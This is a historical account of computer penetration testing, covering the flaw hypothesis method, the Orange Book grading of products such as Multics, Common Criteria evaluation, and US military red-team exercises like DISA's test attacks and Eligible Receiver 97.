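This works because different manufacturers made the same mistakes. On several manufacturers' machines, if a program started reading from a disk and ended before the read finished, the system never released the program's memory, and operators had to restart the machine to get it back. A March 1979 article, *Computer Operating System Vulnerabilities*, apparently from the NSA's in-house magazine, repeats the seven classes and presents them as the penetrator's main targets.

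The catalogue was a limited guide. Abbott and colleagues left out many details that could have helped real attackers, and fixing every flaw they identified would still have left other ways in. A flaw can also fit more than one class. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2024) uses a later scheme to classify a flaw in xterm, a terminal program. The flaw is a wrongly set permission when judged by the attacker's program, but a failed access check when judged by xterm.

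Some researchers hoped that software could search for known patterns of flaws automatically. Carlstedt, Bisbey and Popek explored this approach with military research funding in *Pattern-Directed Protection Evaluation* (1975). Weissman judged the early tools impractical because each processor, operating system and programming language needed its own version. He expected better results as the industry settled on fewer systems and languages.

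### Running the team

Weissman advises testers to look for flaws rather than try to capture a particular target. In the early 1980s, a secretive agency challenged a team to reach a dummy file on a system the agency thought was well protected. The testers took control of the operating system within an hour, but an error in their code started a printer that would not stop, and they had to fix it while an agency observer watched. The agency ended the exercise, convinced that it needed a proper assessment. The contest had shocked the managers, which can be useful, but they still needed someone to find the system's other flaws.

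He also wants the vendor's staff on the team, because they can explain the design and learn the method from the testers. The two sides want opposite results, so the testers need to report progress often and keep the flaws confidential. News of a flaw can leak even from a small group, as happened with one flaw at Michigan.

Team members should move to other work after about six months, because searching thousands of lines of code for mistakes is exhausting and their productivity falls. New testers can learn by working alongside experienced ones.

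### Where the method breaks down

The procedure helps a team organise its ideas but does not generate them, so results still depend on who is on the team, as the Anderson panel complained. According to UC Davis, the method also gives testers no way to cover a system systematically, though a catalogue of flaws helps. The Michigan result suggests that knowledge of a system can partly make up for inexperience in attacking, since the students had used the system for years and had help from the people who ran it.

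Poor documentation makes the search harder. When Irvine and Levin's students attacked Windows CE, Microsoft's operating system for small devices, they had no source code and had to work from books, header files and a debugger. They found flaws, but Windows CE had no significant protection mechanisms, so this was an easy test of the method. Their teachers had expected only a superficial analysis in a 12-week course.

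The search also has no natural end. Under Weissman's plan, it may stop after a set time, after a certain number of flaws, when the testers reach a dummy target or when they have broken the security rules badly enough. In practice it usually stops when the money runs out. He quotes a 1976 SDC study of an IBM operating system in which testers found more than 20 flaws in under 10 hours of work and then kept confirming about one per person per hour, with the total limited only by the time available. Weissman therefore opposed making vendors run such tests for a fixed price until the job was done, and preferred contracts that paid for an agreed amount of work.

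## Grading products against published security criteria

In the 1970s some computer vendors invited tiger teams to attack their products and, if the team found nothing, advertised this as a strength. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that a new team could generally break into such a system within a couple of weeks. The US government responded by publishing many security requirements, including attack testing, and having its own evaluators examine and grade each product against them.

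### The centre at the NSA

The plan came largely from Stephen Walker, who moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978 and took charge of computer security policy there. The Defense Department had until then mostly paid research contractors to build secure systems. Walker wanted ordinary manufacturers to build security into the products they sold to everyone, and a government body to judge the results. Steven Lipner had worked on the Air Force's programme at MITRE and later managed a secure operating system project at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). He writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that manufacturers disliked Walker's plan less than having to build to government specifications.

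The NSA had the expertise, but its staff were used to working in secret and telling contractors exactly what to build. Early in 1980 Walker proposed putting the centre in the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, when Walker explained this to the NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, that August, Inman pounded his desk and threatened to go to the President. He then offered to host a separate centre within the NSA, an outcome he had already agreed with Walker's boss.

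The centre began work in January 1981. Its deputy director, Roger Schell, had led the Air Force's programme. The centre was renamed the National Computer Security Center in 1985.

### What each grade required

The centre published its criteria in August 1983, and the Defense Department reissued them as a standard in December 1985. The criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, sorted products into seven classes, each of which included the requirements of the one below (Department of Defense, 1985). The requirements covered both features, such as passwords, and assurance, meaning the grounds for believing that the protections work.

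The main difference in features was whether access control was discretionary or mandatory. Under discretionary control, a file's owner decides who may use it. Under mandatory control, the system compares the file's classification label with the user's clearance, and the owner cannot override the result.

| Class | Main features added | Main assurance added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | None | None (the product failed to reach a higher class) |
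| C1 | Passwords and discretionary control, possibly only for groups | Tests of the advertised controls and a search for obvious ways around them |
| C2 | Control over individual users, audit records, clearing of storage before reuse | A search for obvious flaws in the new features |
| B1 | Classification labels and mandatory control | A model of the security rules, and expert analysis of the design and code |
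| B2 | Mandatory control over all resources, a login path that other programs cannot imitate | A formal model, modular design, strict control of changes, a search for covert channels, relative resistance to penetration |
| B3 | Alarms for suspicious events, safe recovery after a crash | Security code simple enough to analyse fully, stronger resistance to penetration |
| A1 | None | A mathematical specification of the design, checked against the model, and protected delivery to customers |

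A covert channel is a way to pass information in violation of the security rules. Chokhani (1992) gives the example of a user with secret clearance who cannot read a top secret file but can find out whether it exists. A hostile program with top secret access could create or delete such files to send the user a message, one bit at a time. One Multics developer wrote a tool that sent data from higher to lower classification levels at up to 110 baud, or roughly ten characters a second.

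The Orange Book required penetration testing for B2, B3 and A1. Under its testing guidelines, evaluators of any B product, including B1, also had to design at least 15 tests of their own to try to get around the product's controls. A team of at least three people did this over two to four months, with each member spending at least 30 hours on hands-on testing. For A1, the minimum rose to 25 tests and 50 hours per member, over three to six months. The testers had to know the flaw hypothesis methodology or an equivalent. They could read the source code but otherwise worked under the same constraints as ordinary users.

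The Orange Book required a B2 product to be "relatively resistant to penetration" and its vendor to correct every flaw that testers found. A product could therefore earn B2 after testers had broken into it, as Multics did. For B3, testing could reveal only a few correctable errors in the code and no design flaws. Weissman's account is stricter than the Orange Book's wording, since he writes that penetration testers had to find no flaws at all.

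Even A1 required proof only about the design, not the code. The drafters had planned an A2 class that would extend the proof to the source code, but they moved it to a speculative section on the future. According to *A Stab at A2 Criteria*, an NSA article, they included a requirement only if at least three worked examples of the technique existed. At the time, specialists could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, one person would have needed about 7 to 20 years to verify the 10,000-line kernel of SCOMP, a secure Honeywell minicomputer.

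Robert Boyer and J Moore, who worked on automated proof, called it "nonsense" to trust a program because someone had verified its design. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proofs about code are worthless if the specification is wrong. He added that by the time anyone proved everything, the vendor would be selling a version three or four releases newer.

### How Multics earned its B2

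By 1992, evaluation had four phases:

1. Two or three evaluators visited the vendor and judged whether the product's basic design could reach the intended grade.
2. Three to five evaluators advised the vendor while it built the product.
3. Five to eight evaluators took a course on the product's internals, studied its documents and defended their analysis before a board of experts.
4. The team examined the code, tested the product and wrote a public report, and the centre added the product to its Evaluated Products List.

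The vendor paid to develop the product and its supporting evidence, and the government paid for the evaluators. Details of any vulnerabilities went to the vendor and to government staff who needed them, but not into the public report.

The formal evaluation of Multics began in December 1982, when this process was less settled and the Orange Book had not yet been published. The centre's senior staff expected few difficulties because they had written the B2 requirements with the Pentagon's version of Multics in mind.

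The evidence was weaker than they expected. Multics was supposed to follow a mathematical model of multilevel security that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula had developed at MITRE, but Bell, by then at the NSA, found nothing connecting the design documents to the model. He volunteered to write that explanation himself. He matched each system function to one or more of the model's rules, and the Multics designers corrected his mistakes.

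Penetration testing ran from February to July 1984. Olin Sibert, a Multics expert who consulted for the evaluators, expected no serious flaws. After a day of group discussion, he wrote a successful attack that evening. Multics let users create links to other files, and each link could hold up to 168 characters for the file's location. Sibert hid a forged directory entry in those characters, which let him create an entry point into the privileged ring 0.

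The evaluators' report, as summarised by Van Vleck, gives these figures:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Suspected flaws | 106 |
| Suspicions investigated | 84 |
| Flaws confirmed | 70 |
| Share of confirmed flaws that testers could not exploit | 75% |

Sibert remembers five flaws that gave complete control of the system and about a dozen minor ones. This fits the report if he was counting only the exploitable flaws, which would number 17 or 18. The team confirmed 83% of the suspected flaws it investigated, far above the 12–25% Weissman gives for a typical test, but most of the confirmed flaws were harmless. All of them were errors in the code rather than the design. Sibert estimates that the search took one to two person-years.

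The flaws were easy to repair. Honeywell had more trouble with what Multics lacked, including records of successful access to files, separate roles for administrators, and adequate functional tests. Schaefer, who was on the centre's senior staff, complained that the evaluators went out of their way to find fault. He and his colleagues had expected testers to break into a B2 Multics more than once. Sibert replied that the evaluators had applied the criteria as written, and that senior staff were often too optimistic about the products.

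Multics received its B2 grade in the summer of 1985 (Sibert remembers July, while Van Vleck's timeline has 1 September). Counting to the later date, the evaluation took 33 months. The centre awarded the grade partly on Honeywell's promise to finish more tests and documents. The final report followed in June 1986. Honeywell cancelled Multics that same month, so it never did the promised work. Van Vleck lists the total cost to Honeywell as an open question.

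The grade also made later changes more expensive. Specially trained staff had to review every change to the security software, run a set of security tests, and try the change on working systems before it went to other customers. Gary Dixon, who ran these reviews for about two years, remembers that they found only a few minor problems. By 1992 the centre had a formal programme for keeping grades up to date.

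### Accreditation and the cost of repairs

Even a graded product needed accreditation before anyone could put secrets on it. In accreditation, a responsible official decides to let a particular system operate despite its remaining risks. The evaluators had considered only the product, but the official also had to consider the system's users, data and building.

Weissman compares accreditation to a jury trial. The buyer's representative prosecutes by looking for weaknesses, and the vendor defends the product. The evaluators are the jury and weigh the evidence. The accrediting official is the judge and decides whether the product is strong enough for the threats it will face. Penetration testers use the vendor's evidence to look for flaws, and their results become evidence too. The comparison is imperfect because the evaluators, unlike a jury, gathered some of the evidence themselves by attacking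 the product.

Weissman records a dispute about when to run penetration tests on systems built under government contract. The government wanted the test done before or during acceptance, when the customer agrees that the vendor has delivered what it promised. The government argued that the vendor had committed to the security requirement in its bid, along with the price and schedule. If testers found flaws after acceptance, the vendor might refuse to fix them without more money, and the system would sit unused in the meantime because nobody could operate it without accreditation.

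Vendors wanted the penetration test to come after acceptance. They could control a system's performance and schedule, but not this open-ended test, which government staff ran. If it came before acceptance, the vendor would have to keep a team on its payroll while it waited, and could not predict the cost of repairs. Fixing a design flaw might mean changing the specifications, code, manuals and proofs, then repeating the tests.

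Weissman does not settle the argument, but he reports that in recent contracts testing came before acceptance when the government reimbursed the vendor's costs and paid a fee, and after acceptance when the price was fixed. The government probably carried most of the financial risk either way. The position was clearer for off-the-shelf products, because a vendor that wanted a grade had to repair the flaws before receiving one.

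### Disputes over the wording

Early on, vendors misjudged what the evaluators would accept. A 1982 draft of the criteria named IBM's security add-on RACF as an example of a C2 product, but RACF received only a C1 in 1984. Lipner recalls that this was apparently because RACF did not ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much, but a competing product had it and earned a C2.

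Other disputes came from the wording of the criteria. C2 products had to control access to "named objects", such as files, but it was unclear whether these included the channels that running programs use to communicate. An online forum for evaluators and vendors collected more than 2,500 entries on such questions between 1985 and 2000. One 1988 entry defined "security relevant" as anything that "the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

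The evaluators also began to insist on detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required very little design documentation at those levels. They argued that they couldn't understand a system without them. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but that the vendors' own programmers didn't use.

Earl Boebert, who managed Honeywell's Multics Special Projects office, thinks that what he calls "criteria creep" ended the scheme. As threats grew, evaluators interpreted the same requirements more strictly, so a vendor that arrived two years later paid more for the same grade. The centre could not freeze its interpretations without approving outdated protection, or apply new ones to old products without making their vendors pay again.

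### Why the high grades found few buyers

DEC's secure operating system for its VAX computers took so long to develop that the market changed before it was ready. DEC conceived it in 1981, had a working prototype by 1984 and began full field tests in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer VAX machines, and many customers had moved from time-sharing to workstations. The system also did not support Ethernet, a common type of local network, and export controls would have made it hard to sell even to close NATO allies. DEC cancelled the project in 1990 because Lipner, the manager responsible, judged that it would lose money.

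Products that reached the top grade, A1, had similar problems. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military data network, received its A1 in 1991 after five years of evaluation. SCOMP, the first product to earn an A1, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with a B3, so the company aimed for the lower grade.

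Government buyers contributed to the low sales of products with high security grades. One person MacKenzie and Pottinger interviewed said that agencies would ask for strong security when they invited bids, then waive or weaken the requirement. Agencies could usually get something cheaper and more modern with a lower grade. Vendors of the highly graded products had to spread their costs over few customers, which pushed prices up further.

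Commercial customers did not make up the difference. Banks cared more about unauthorised changes to their data than about disclosure, and they had no use for military classification labels. Even some military users struggled with mandatory access control. In a Navy experiment with secure electronic messages, a system that followed the Bell-LaPadula model was almost unusable unless some programs could break the model's rules.

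The scheme completed 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, counting some products more than once. Only 15 were at B2 or above. In the late 1980s the centre shifted its focus to the lower grades with the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy gave agencies five years to adopt C2 protection for national security information, and most major vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at that level. This made the scheme busier, but C2 did not require penetration testing.

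*Musings on a Book of Orange* credits the campaign with helping to strengthen security in Windows NT, the basis of today's Windows. Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added such security features anyway. As of 1996, the Windows NT grade covered only computers with disabled floppy drives and no network connection.

Conflict between agencies also weakened the centre. The NSA merged its computer security work with its older communications security organisation in 1985, although Walker had wanted to keep computer security separate from that organisation's secretive culture. In 1990, the NSA absorbed the centre's research and evaluation work. Civil libertarians opposed attempts to extend the NSA's role to civilian computing, and Congress forced the government to drop the most controversial parts.

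In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and Lipner writes that graded products resisted attack no better than others. Defenders of the scheme can reply that most of these products had low grades, and that the top-graded systems did resist attack. Dixon, for example, recalls no significant problems in Multics releases after the system received its B2 grade, but this is weak evidence because it is one engineer's memory of a cancelled product that few people had reason to attack. SCOMP's sales figures suggest that it was an equally rare target. The best-supported benefit of grading is that the Multics evaluators found five critical flaws and Honeywell repaired them.

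### Common Criteria and laboratories paid by vendors

The NSA's centre accepted only American vendors, so other countries set up their own schemes, and companies selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two evaluations. European officials also objected that each Orange Book class combined features with assurance. A simple device with few features could not earn a high grade, even if its makers could prove that it worked correctly. The international Common Criteria, which replaced both the American and European criteria in 1999, largely separated features from assurance. The American programme's *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)* states that it was no longer starting Orange Book evaluations, though a few were still under way.

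Product evaluation also moved out of government. During the 1990s, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (formerly the Bureau of Standards) planned to have commercial laboratories evaluate products at B1 and below. Under the Common Criteria, national authorities license the laboratories and review their reports, but the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory.

The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson criticised this arrangement in 2001. A vendor has a reason to pick the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, and a laboratory known for strictness may lose customers. Government evaluators had the opposite incentive, since they lost nothing by demanding another document. Anderson's argument is plausible, but it does not show how often laboratories have been lenient. Researchers could test this directly by sending the same product to several laboratories, without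 telling them about the test, and comparing the results.

Early Common Criteria evaluations kept much of the Orange Book's paperwork, and by 2005 some national authorities were questioning whether it worked. They eventually concluded that examining products in detail, with all the design documents this required, brought no benefit, and moved towards narrow lists of features with tests for each. In 2014 the American authority announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and limited them to functional tests of specific features.

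The Common Criteria remains in use. In 2014, seventeen countries carried out evaluations and another nine accepted the results. A revised edition appeared in 2022, and a European Union certification scheme based on the criteria began to apply in February 2025.

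## Attack exercises on live military networks and weapons

An Orange Book grade covered a product as its evaluators had set it up, not the network it later joined or the people who ran it. By the mid-1990s, this left out much of what the US military needed to know. The Defense Department had over 2.1 million computers and 10,000 local networks, and it exchanged unclassified but sometimes sensitive information over the internet. An intruder could get into a graded product if an administrator had chosen a weak password, and could stay there if nobody read the logs.

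Military testers therefore began to attack working organisations. They still looked for a way in, but they also recorded whether staff noticed the attack, whether anyone reported it, and what the defenders did next, none of which a list of flaws would show. A unit that removes intruders within an hour may be safer than one that has fewer flaws but nobody watching for attacks.

### How an exercise runs

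Staff who expect an attack will look for it, so a test of detection has to surprise them. But someone must be able to tell the testers from a real intruder who happens to arrive in the same week. The US military's current rules, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), deal with this by letting a few people know. Together with auditors' accounts of earlier tests, they suggest a sequence of five steps:

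1. The official responsible for a network authorises the team to enter it for a particular event. A team that works outside its own organisation's part of the network also needs explicit permission from US Cyber Command, which directs military operations in cyberspace.
2. The organisers inform a few "trusted agents" at each site, who sign non-disclosure agreements before they learn anything about the test.
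3. The team attacks. The headquarters that defends the department's networks receives enough information to keep the test apart from real intrusions.
4. The testers compare their own record with what the staff detected and reported. If nobody noticed, they may tell the operators about the attack, so that they can at least test the response.
5. The testers brief the site, and the organisation decides which flaws to repair, reduce or accept.

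A team needs approval before it can do this work across the department's networks. A service or agency nominates the team, and the NSA evaluates whether it can imitate an enemy with little risk to the networks. If the NSA certifies the team, it recommends it to Cyber Command for accreditation. (Accreditation here permits people to attack, whereas the accreditation of a computer system permits it to operate.)

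Approved teams act as testers, attacking systems that the department is still buying; as assessors, looking for weaknesses in networks already in use; and as aggressors, playing the enemy in training exercises. Each part of the department must report every year which requests for a red team went unmet, so there are presumably too few teams. Financial regulators have since ordered similar exercises at banks.

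### The 38,000 test attacks

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which supports the department's shared networks, began a test programme in 1992. Its staff tried to break into computers at military sites over the internet, at the sites' request. They used only techniques widely available online and targeted weaknesses that DISA had already publicised in its alerts. Afterwards, DISA briefed each site's staff in detail and typically worked out a plan with them to strengthen defences.

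The General Accounting Office published the results in GAO's *Information Security* (1996):

| Stage | Attacks | Share of the stage before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried | 38,000 | |
| Succeeded | about 24,700 | 65% |
| Detected by the site | 988 | 4% |
| Reported to DISA | 267 | 27% |

Staff missed 96% of the successful attacks and did not report nearly three quarters of the ones they saw. GAO reported that about 1 in 150 successful attacks drew an active response, but its own figures give about 1 in 93. The auditors seem to have divided by the wrong total, since the ratio for all attacks, including failed ones, is 1 in 142.

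DISA also used its test results to estimate the number of real attacks. Military installations reported 53 attacks in 1992 and 559 in 1995, and DISA thought the true number for 1995 might be as high as 250,000. Multiplying 559 by 142 gives only about 80,000, so DISA must have made further assumptions to reach 250,000. Any such estimate also assumes that real attackers are about as easy to spot as DISA's staff were.

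The sites were not a random sample either. By March 1996 DISA and the services had assessed less than 1% of the department's systems, and had tested some installations several times. A commander who asks for a test may run a better network than most, or may suspect that it is worse, so it's hard to say which way this biased the 65%. The figure probably understates how often a foreign intelligence service with secret methods would have succeeded at the same sites.

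Staffing problems contributed much to poor detection. The auditors interviewed 24 people who managed or secured systems at four installations, and 16 said they lacked the time, experience or training to do the job properly. In an Air Force survey, 325 of 709 system administrators did not know the procedures for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, and 377 of 706 handled security only as a side duty. Even so, the Air Force's own tests found better detection than DISA's did. Officials credited the Air Force's emergency response team, which was larger and more experienced than those of the Army and Navy.

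A real intrusion fitted the pattern in March and April 1994, when two hackers broke into Rome Laboratory, the Air Force research centre in New York State where Karger and Schell had rehearsed their attacks on Multics. The hackers made more than 150 intrusions and controlled the laboratory's support systems for several days. The Air Force did not notice for at least three days, and responding cost it more than $500,000 at the laboratory alone.

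### Eligible Receiver

DISA tested sites to help each one improve. In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held a much larger exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, in which an NSA red team played North Korea, Iran and Cuba. In the scenario, these countries wanted to force the United States to change its policies towards them. Officials from several agencies formed a defending "blue team" that had to recommend responses.

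Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, pieces the exercise together from declassified documents and an earlier history. It had three phases:

- attacks on civilian infrastructure, especially the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight American cities
- attacks on military telephones, faxes and computers, first at US Pacific Command and then at the Pentagon and elsewhere
- physical attacks, including hostage-taking at satellite tracking sites in Guam and Hawaii, and the hijacking of a ship at sea by people playing North Korean special forces

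The documents describe the attacks on power systems as events in a fictional scenario, though the team did demonstrate that it could compromise civilian networks. It actually penetrated the Defense Department's networks and seriously degraded the military's command and control, using off-the-shelf equipment and tools commonly available on the internet. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said afterwards that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" and that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have.

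The blue team also struggled to decide who should respond. A Marine Corps general observing the exercise noted that it was hard to tell ordinary crime from a directed attack, and therefore hard to choose between law enforcement and the military. Testing one site's computers could hardly have exposed this problem, because it lay in how the government divided responsibility between agencies.

A series of real intrusions known as Solar Sunrise followed within months and reinforced the lesson. In December 1998 the department set up its first joint command for defending its networks. This command became Cyber Command after several reorganisations. The department also sped up plans for a system of network alert levels, modelled on the one for military readiness.

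Eligible Receiver is weaker evidence than its influence suggests. The released documents contain no counts of attacks tried, detected or reported that are comparable with DISA's figures, and the briefing slides are heavily redacted. Much of the public information about the hacking comes from the attackers, who won the exercise.

### Testing weapons

Modern ships, aircraft and missiles also depend on software and networks, but the department was slow to prioritise their cybersecurity. In 2014 it began requiring operational tests of major weapons to treat cyber threats as rigorously as other threats. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), from the renamed Government Accountability Office (GAO), draws on test reports from 2012 to 2017 and interviews with officials at nine weapons programmes.

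Nearly all the major weapons that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws that could cause their missions to fail. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens and disrupt the system while they worked. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

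Few of these attacks needed advanced methods. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, which testers looked up on the internet. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though a Pentagon test official thought such times were a poor measure of security because a determined enemy could spend months trying to break in. Routine scans shut down parts of some systems, and one test had to stop for safety reasons.

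Some systems did better. One kept out remote attackers but failed against insiders and "near-siders" (people with physical access but no account, such as visitors touring a ship).

The detection tests exposed failures that nobody could have found by examining the equipment alone. On one system the intrusion alarm correctly identified the attack, but operators had learned to ignore it because it always showed red. On another, testers rebooted the system to imitate an attack, and the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed by itself. One test team worked unnoticed for several weeks, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately "noisy". When operators did respond, they did not always succeed. In one test the attackers easily got around their attempts to block them, and in another the operators needed outside help to restore the system.

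GAO chose these cases as illustrations and withheld the names of the weapons, so the cases don't show how common each failure was. The systems were still in development, and their makers could repair flaws before the weapons entered service. But the tests were less demanding than a real attack in several ways. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system. One team was not allowed to attack the contractor's corporate network, on which the weapon relied, and another could not attack through classified networks. None of the tests the auditors reviewed covered counterfeit parts.

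### Why the same flaws came back

In one weapons test, the programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws that an earlier assessment had found, and the testers used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution and blamed a contractor's error for the failure to implement it. In another test, the team exploited 10 flaws from earlier assessments.

The weapons programmes had often left weaknesses unrepaired. Many of the sites that DISA tested probably had too, because its staff were attacking weaknesses that the agency had already warned the services about. The Anderson panel was troubled by a different failure, in which attackers broke into a system even after extensive repairs.

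Some programme officials doubted that the tests meant much, complaining that testers received more information and access than an enemy would have and that their reliance on the programme office to point out problem areas was unrealistic. Testers and NSA officials replied that a real enemy has far more time and money than a test team, and that giving the team a head start partly makes up for this. This is a good answer if the attacker is a capable state, which could spend months learning what the testers had been told in a day. It is weaker if the attacker is an amateur, but many of the flaws needed little inside knowledge.

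Other officials trusted their security controls. Staff at one agency were confident that their systems were secure, but as evidence they offered a list of installed controls rather than test results. Testers routinely defeated controls like these. One system, for example, gave administrators and ordinary users different powers but sent passwords across its internal network unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

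Money and authority also mattered. In 1996 the department had no policy requiring anyone to correct the flaws testers found. Installation commanders often gave security a low priority, and administrators were short of time. GAO returned to the subject in 1999 with *DOD Information Security*, whose subtitle begins "Serious Weaknesses Continue".

The problem also continued after the 2018 review. A 2020 follow-up audit by the Department of Defense's inspector general examined what the department's organisations had done about flaws found by red teams. It recommended, for example, that the head of US Southern Command rank the unrepaired flaws by risk, deal with the serious ones immediately, and put any that had to wait into an approved plan. Four of the recommendations were still open in June 2026. The inspector general also planned another audit, *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components*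 (2020), to check whether weapons programmes had acted on their test results, but apparently terminated it.

The 2024 red team rules were partly a response to the follow-up audit. Every part of the department must now record and report what it has done about each flaw a red team finds, and must have one office that tracks this work. Each part must also have a process for directing money to the most dangerous flaws first. The auditors had found requirements of this kind missing in 1996. But an organisation may still formally accept a flaw instead of repairing it, so the same flaw can turn up in a later test without anyone breaking the rules.

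### What makes a red team useful

Red teams of other kinds had the same trouble getting people to act. A Defense Science Board task force studied them in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), which defines a red team as any group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans or assumptions. The board's chairman called the Defense Department's record with red teams "mixed at best". The role of red teams in computer security was also unsettled. In 2001 a senior official asked where they fitted into the department's defences, and the Defense Science Board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001) took up the question.

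The task force thought much of the difficulty was balancing independence against contact with the people under test. A red team that works too closely with them may start telling its sponsor what the sponsor wants to hear, while one that keeps too far away becomes another outside critic. Teams also failed because they did not take the job seriously, sometimes lacking a clear objective, or because they leaked their findings and lost the trust of the people in charge.

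The best example of success was a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might find American missile submarines. It had steady funding and full access to technical details. It reported to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes.

Adversarial testing may have little effect when its findings have no clear route to a decision. In one missile defence programme, small groups of young engineers without classified information used commercial parts to design and build devices to defeat American defences, and several worked in flight tests. The Defense Science Board could not tell whether this work had much effect on the missile defence programme. The organisers of Millennium Challenge, a large war game in 2002, promised the opposing side some freedom to act but then scripted events so tightly that it had none.

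Timing also matters. Managers often call in a red team only after they have spent too much to change course easily, but a heavy-handed red team can kill a new idea before anyone has developed it. The task force thought the organisation's culture might matter most, and that those most in need of a red team were often the least willing to listen to one.

By these standards, DISA's testers had good contact with the sites they attacked but lacked support from senior officials, since nobody was required to fix the weaknesses they found. Eligible Receiver alarmed the department's leaders directly, which may be why it led to a new command within 18 months.

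### From testing to offence

The Navy's submarine programme also had what the task force called a "shadow" customer, because working out how an enemy might find American submarines also helped the Navy hunt Soviet ones. Hunt (2012) argues in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar* that something similar happened with computers. Analysts working for the Defense Department became expert at breaking into time-sharing systems to judge their security, and American intelligence agencies eventually used such techniques to attack other countries.

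Hunt thinks official silence hid this from the public. In an interview for William & Mary's *In Cyberwars, U.S. equal parts problem, solution*, he said that in the early 1980s defence officials warned reporters about teenage hackers and the Soviet Union while the United States carried out some of its first offensive operations. The reporters depended on these officials and did not ask about them. One of Hunt's examples is a CIA plan to sabotage a Soviet gas pipeline, though people still dispute whether the reported explosion took place. Another is Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment and became public only because a programming error let it spread across the internet.

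There is good evidence that defensive testing produced methods as useful to spies as to testers. Karger and Schell, for example, had worked out how to plant a trap door in a manufacturer's product so that it would be shipped to customers. It is harder to show that offensive programmes grew out of defensive ones, because the agencies kept their operations secret and could have developed the same skills separately.

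If Hunt is right, a government that finds a flaw has a reason not to disclose it. Reporting the flaw to the manufacturer protects the government's own computers, but it also lets foreign users of the same product protect theirs. An agency that both defends networks and spies on them, as the NSA does, has to choose each time whether to report the flaw or keep it secret for spying.

Secrecy about a test doesn't prove an offensive motive, though. The auditors withheld details of the weapons they reviewed because an enemy could have used them. That reason is much weaker for a 1997 exercise that used common tools. Michael Sare, who led the NSA's red team in Eligible Receiver, has campaigned with Abernethy to get the records released, and was surprised that the government was still withholding some of them more than 20 years later.

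## How penetration testing entered the software industry

In the early 1970s, tiger teams mostly attacked commercial computers, because the military bought the same mainframes as banks and universities. Manufacturers therefore had to worry about the same flaws, and contractors who could find them could sell that skill to a manufacturer as easily as to the government.

### IBM attacks its own product

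In 1976 the IBM researchers Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips published *Penetrating an Operating System*, which describes an attack on IBM's own VM/370. They worked with SDC and used its flaw hypothesis methodology. They wanted to use the flaws to learn how to design safer systems.

VM/370 gave each user what looked like a complete computer, called a virtual machine. Users could run any operating system on it, while a control program underneath managed the real hardware and stepped in whenever a virtual machine tried a privileged operation (Seawright and MacKinnon, *VM/370*, 1979). This kept users well isolated from one another, and the study found that the design's relative simplicity was its best protection.

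Most of the weaknesses involved input and output. On IBM's mainframes, separate processors called channels moved data between memory and devices such as disks. A channel ran its own short program and could read or write any part of memory, so the control program had to inspect each user's channel program and translate it into a safe one. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, summarise three of the flaws. The published study gave few details of one, but the other two show how the inspection could fail:

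- Some older IBM software used channel programs that changed themselves as they ran. To support it, VM/370 left parts of these programs in the user's own memory. An attacker could imitate the old software and change the commands just before the channel ran them, so that it overwrote part of VM/370.
- Channel commands varied in length, and the inspection assumed that each word in a program had one fixed meaning. An attacker could make the program jump back into the middle of a long command, so the channel treated the rest of it as a new command that the inspection had missed. This could tie up the machine, expose restricted files or give the attacker complete control.

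The first flaw, like those in Multics and the Michigan system, allowed something to change after the system had checked it. It was also awkward for a manufacturer to repair, because customers' existing software relied on the feature. Landwehr and colleagues suggest that IBM may have knowingly traded some security for efficiency and compatibility.

It is unclear how much IBM changed in response. Its 1979 overview credited VM/370 with "a high degree of system integrity and security", and Attanasio wrote about security measures for the same hardware in that issue of the journal. But *VM/370 Security*, an online post by Eager (1984), quotes someone who remembered reading that IBM promised to fix any security hole in MVS, another of its operating systems, but not in VM. SDC built a high-security version of VM/370 for the Defense Department, though Landwehr and colleagues list a flaw in that version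 too.

### Testers for hire

People also took the practice with them when they changed jobs. After the Air Force, Paul Karger went to DEC, where he founded the secure systems department and led the early design of the VAX system that Lipner later cancelled. IEEE's *A Passing* (2010) traces his career from DEC to IBM's research laboratory in New York State.

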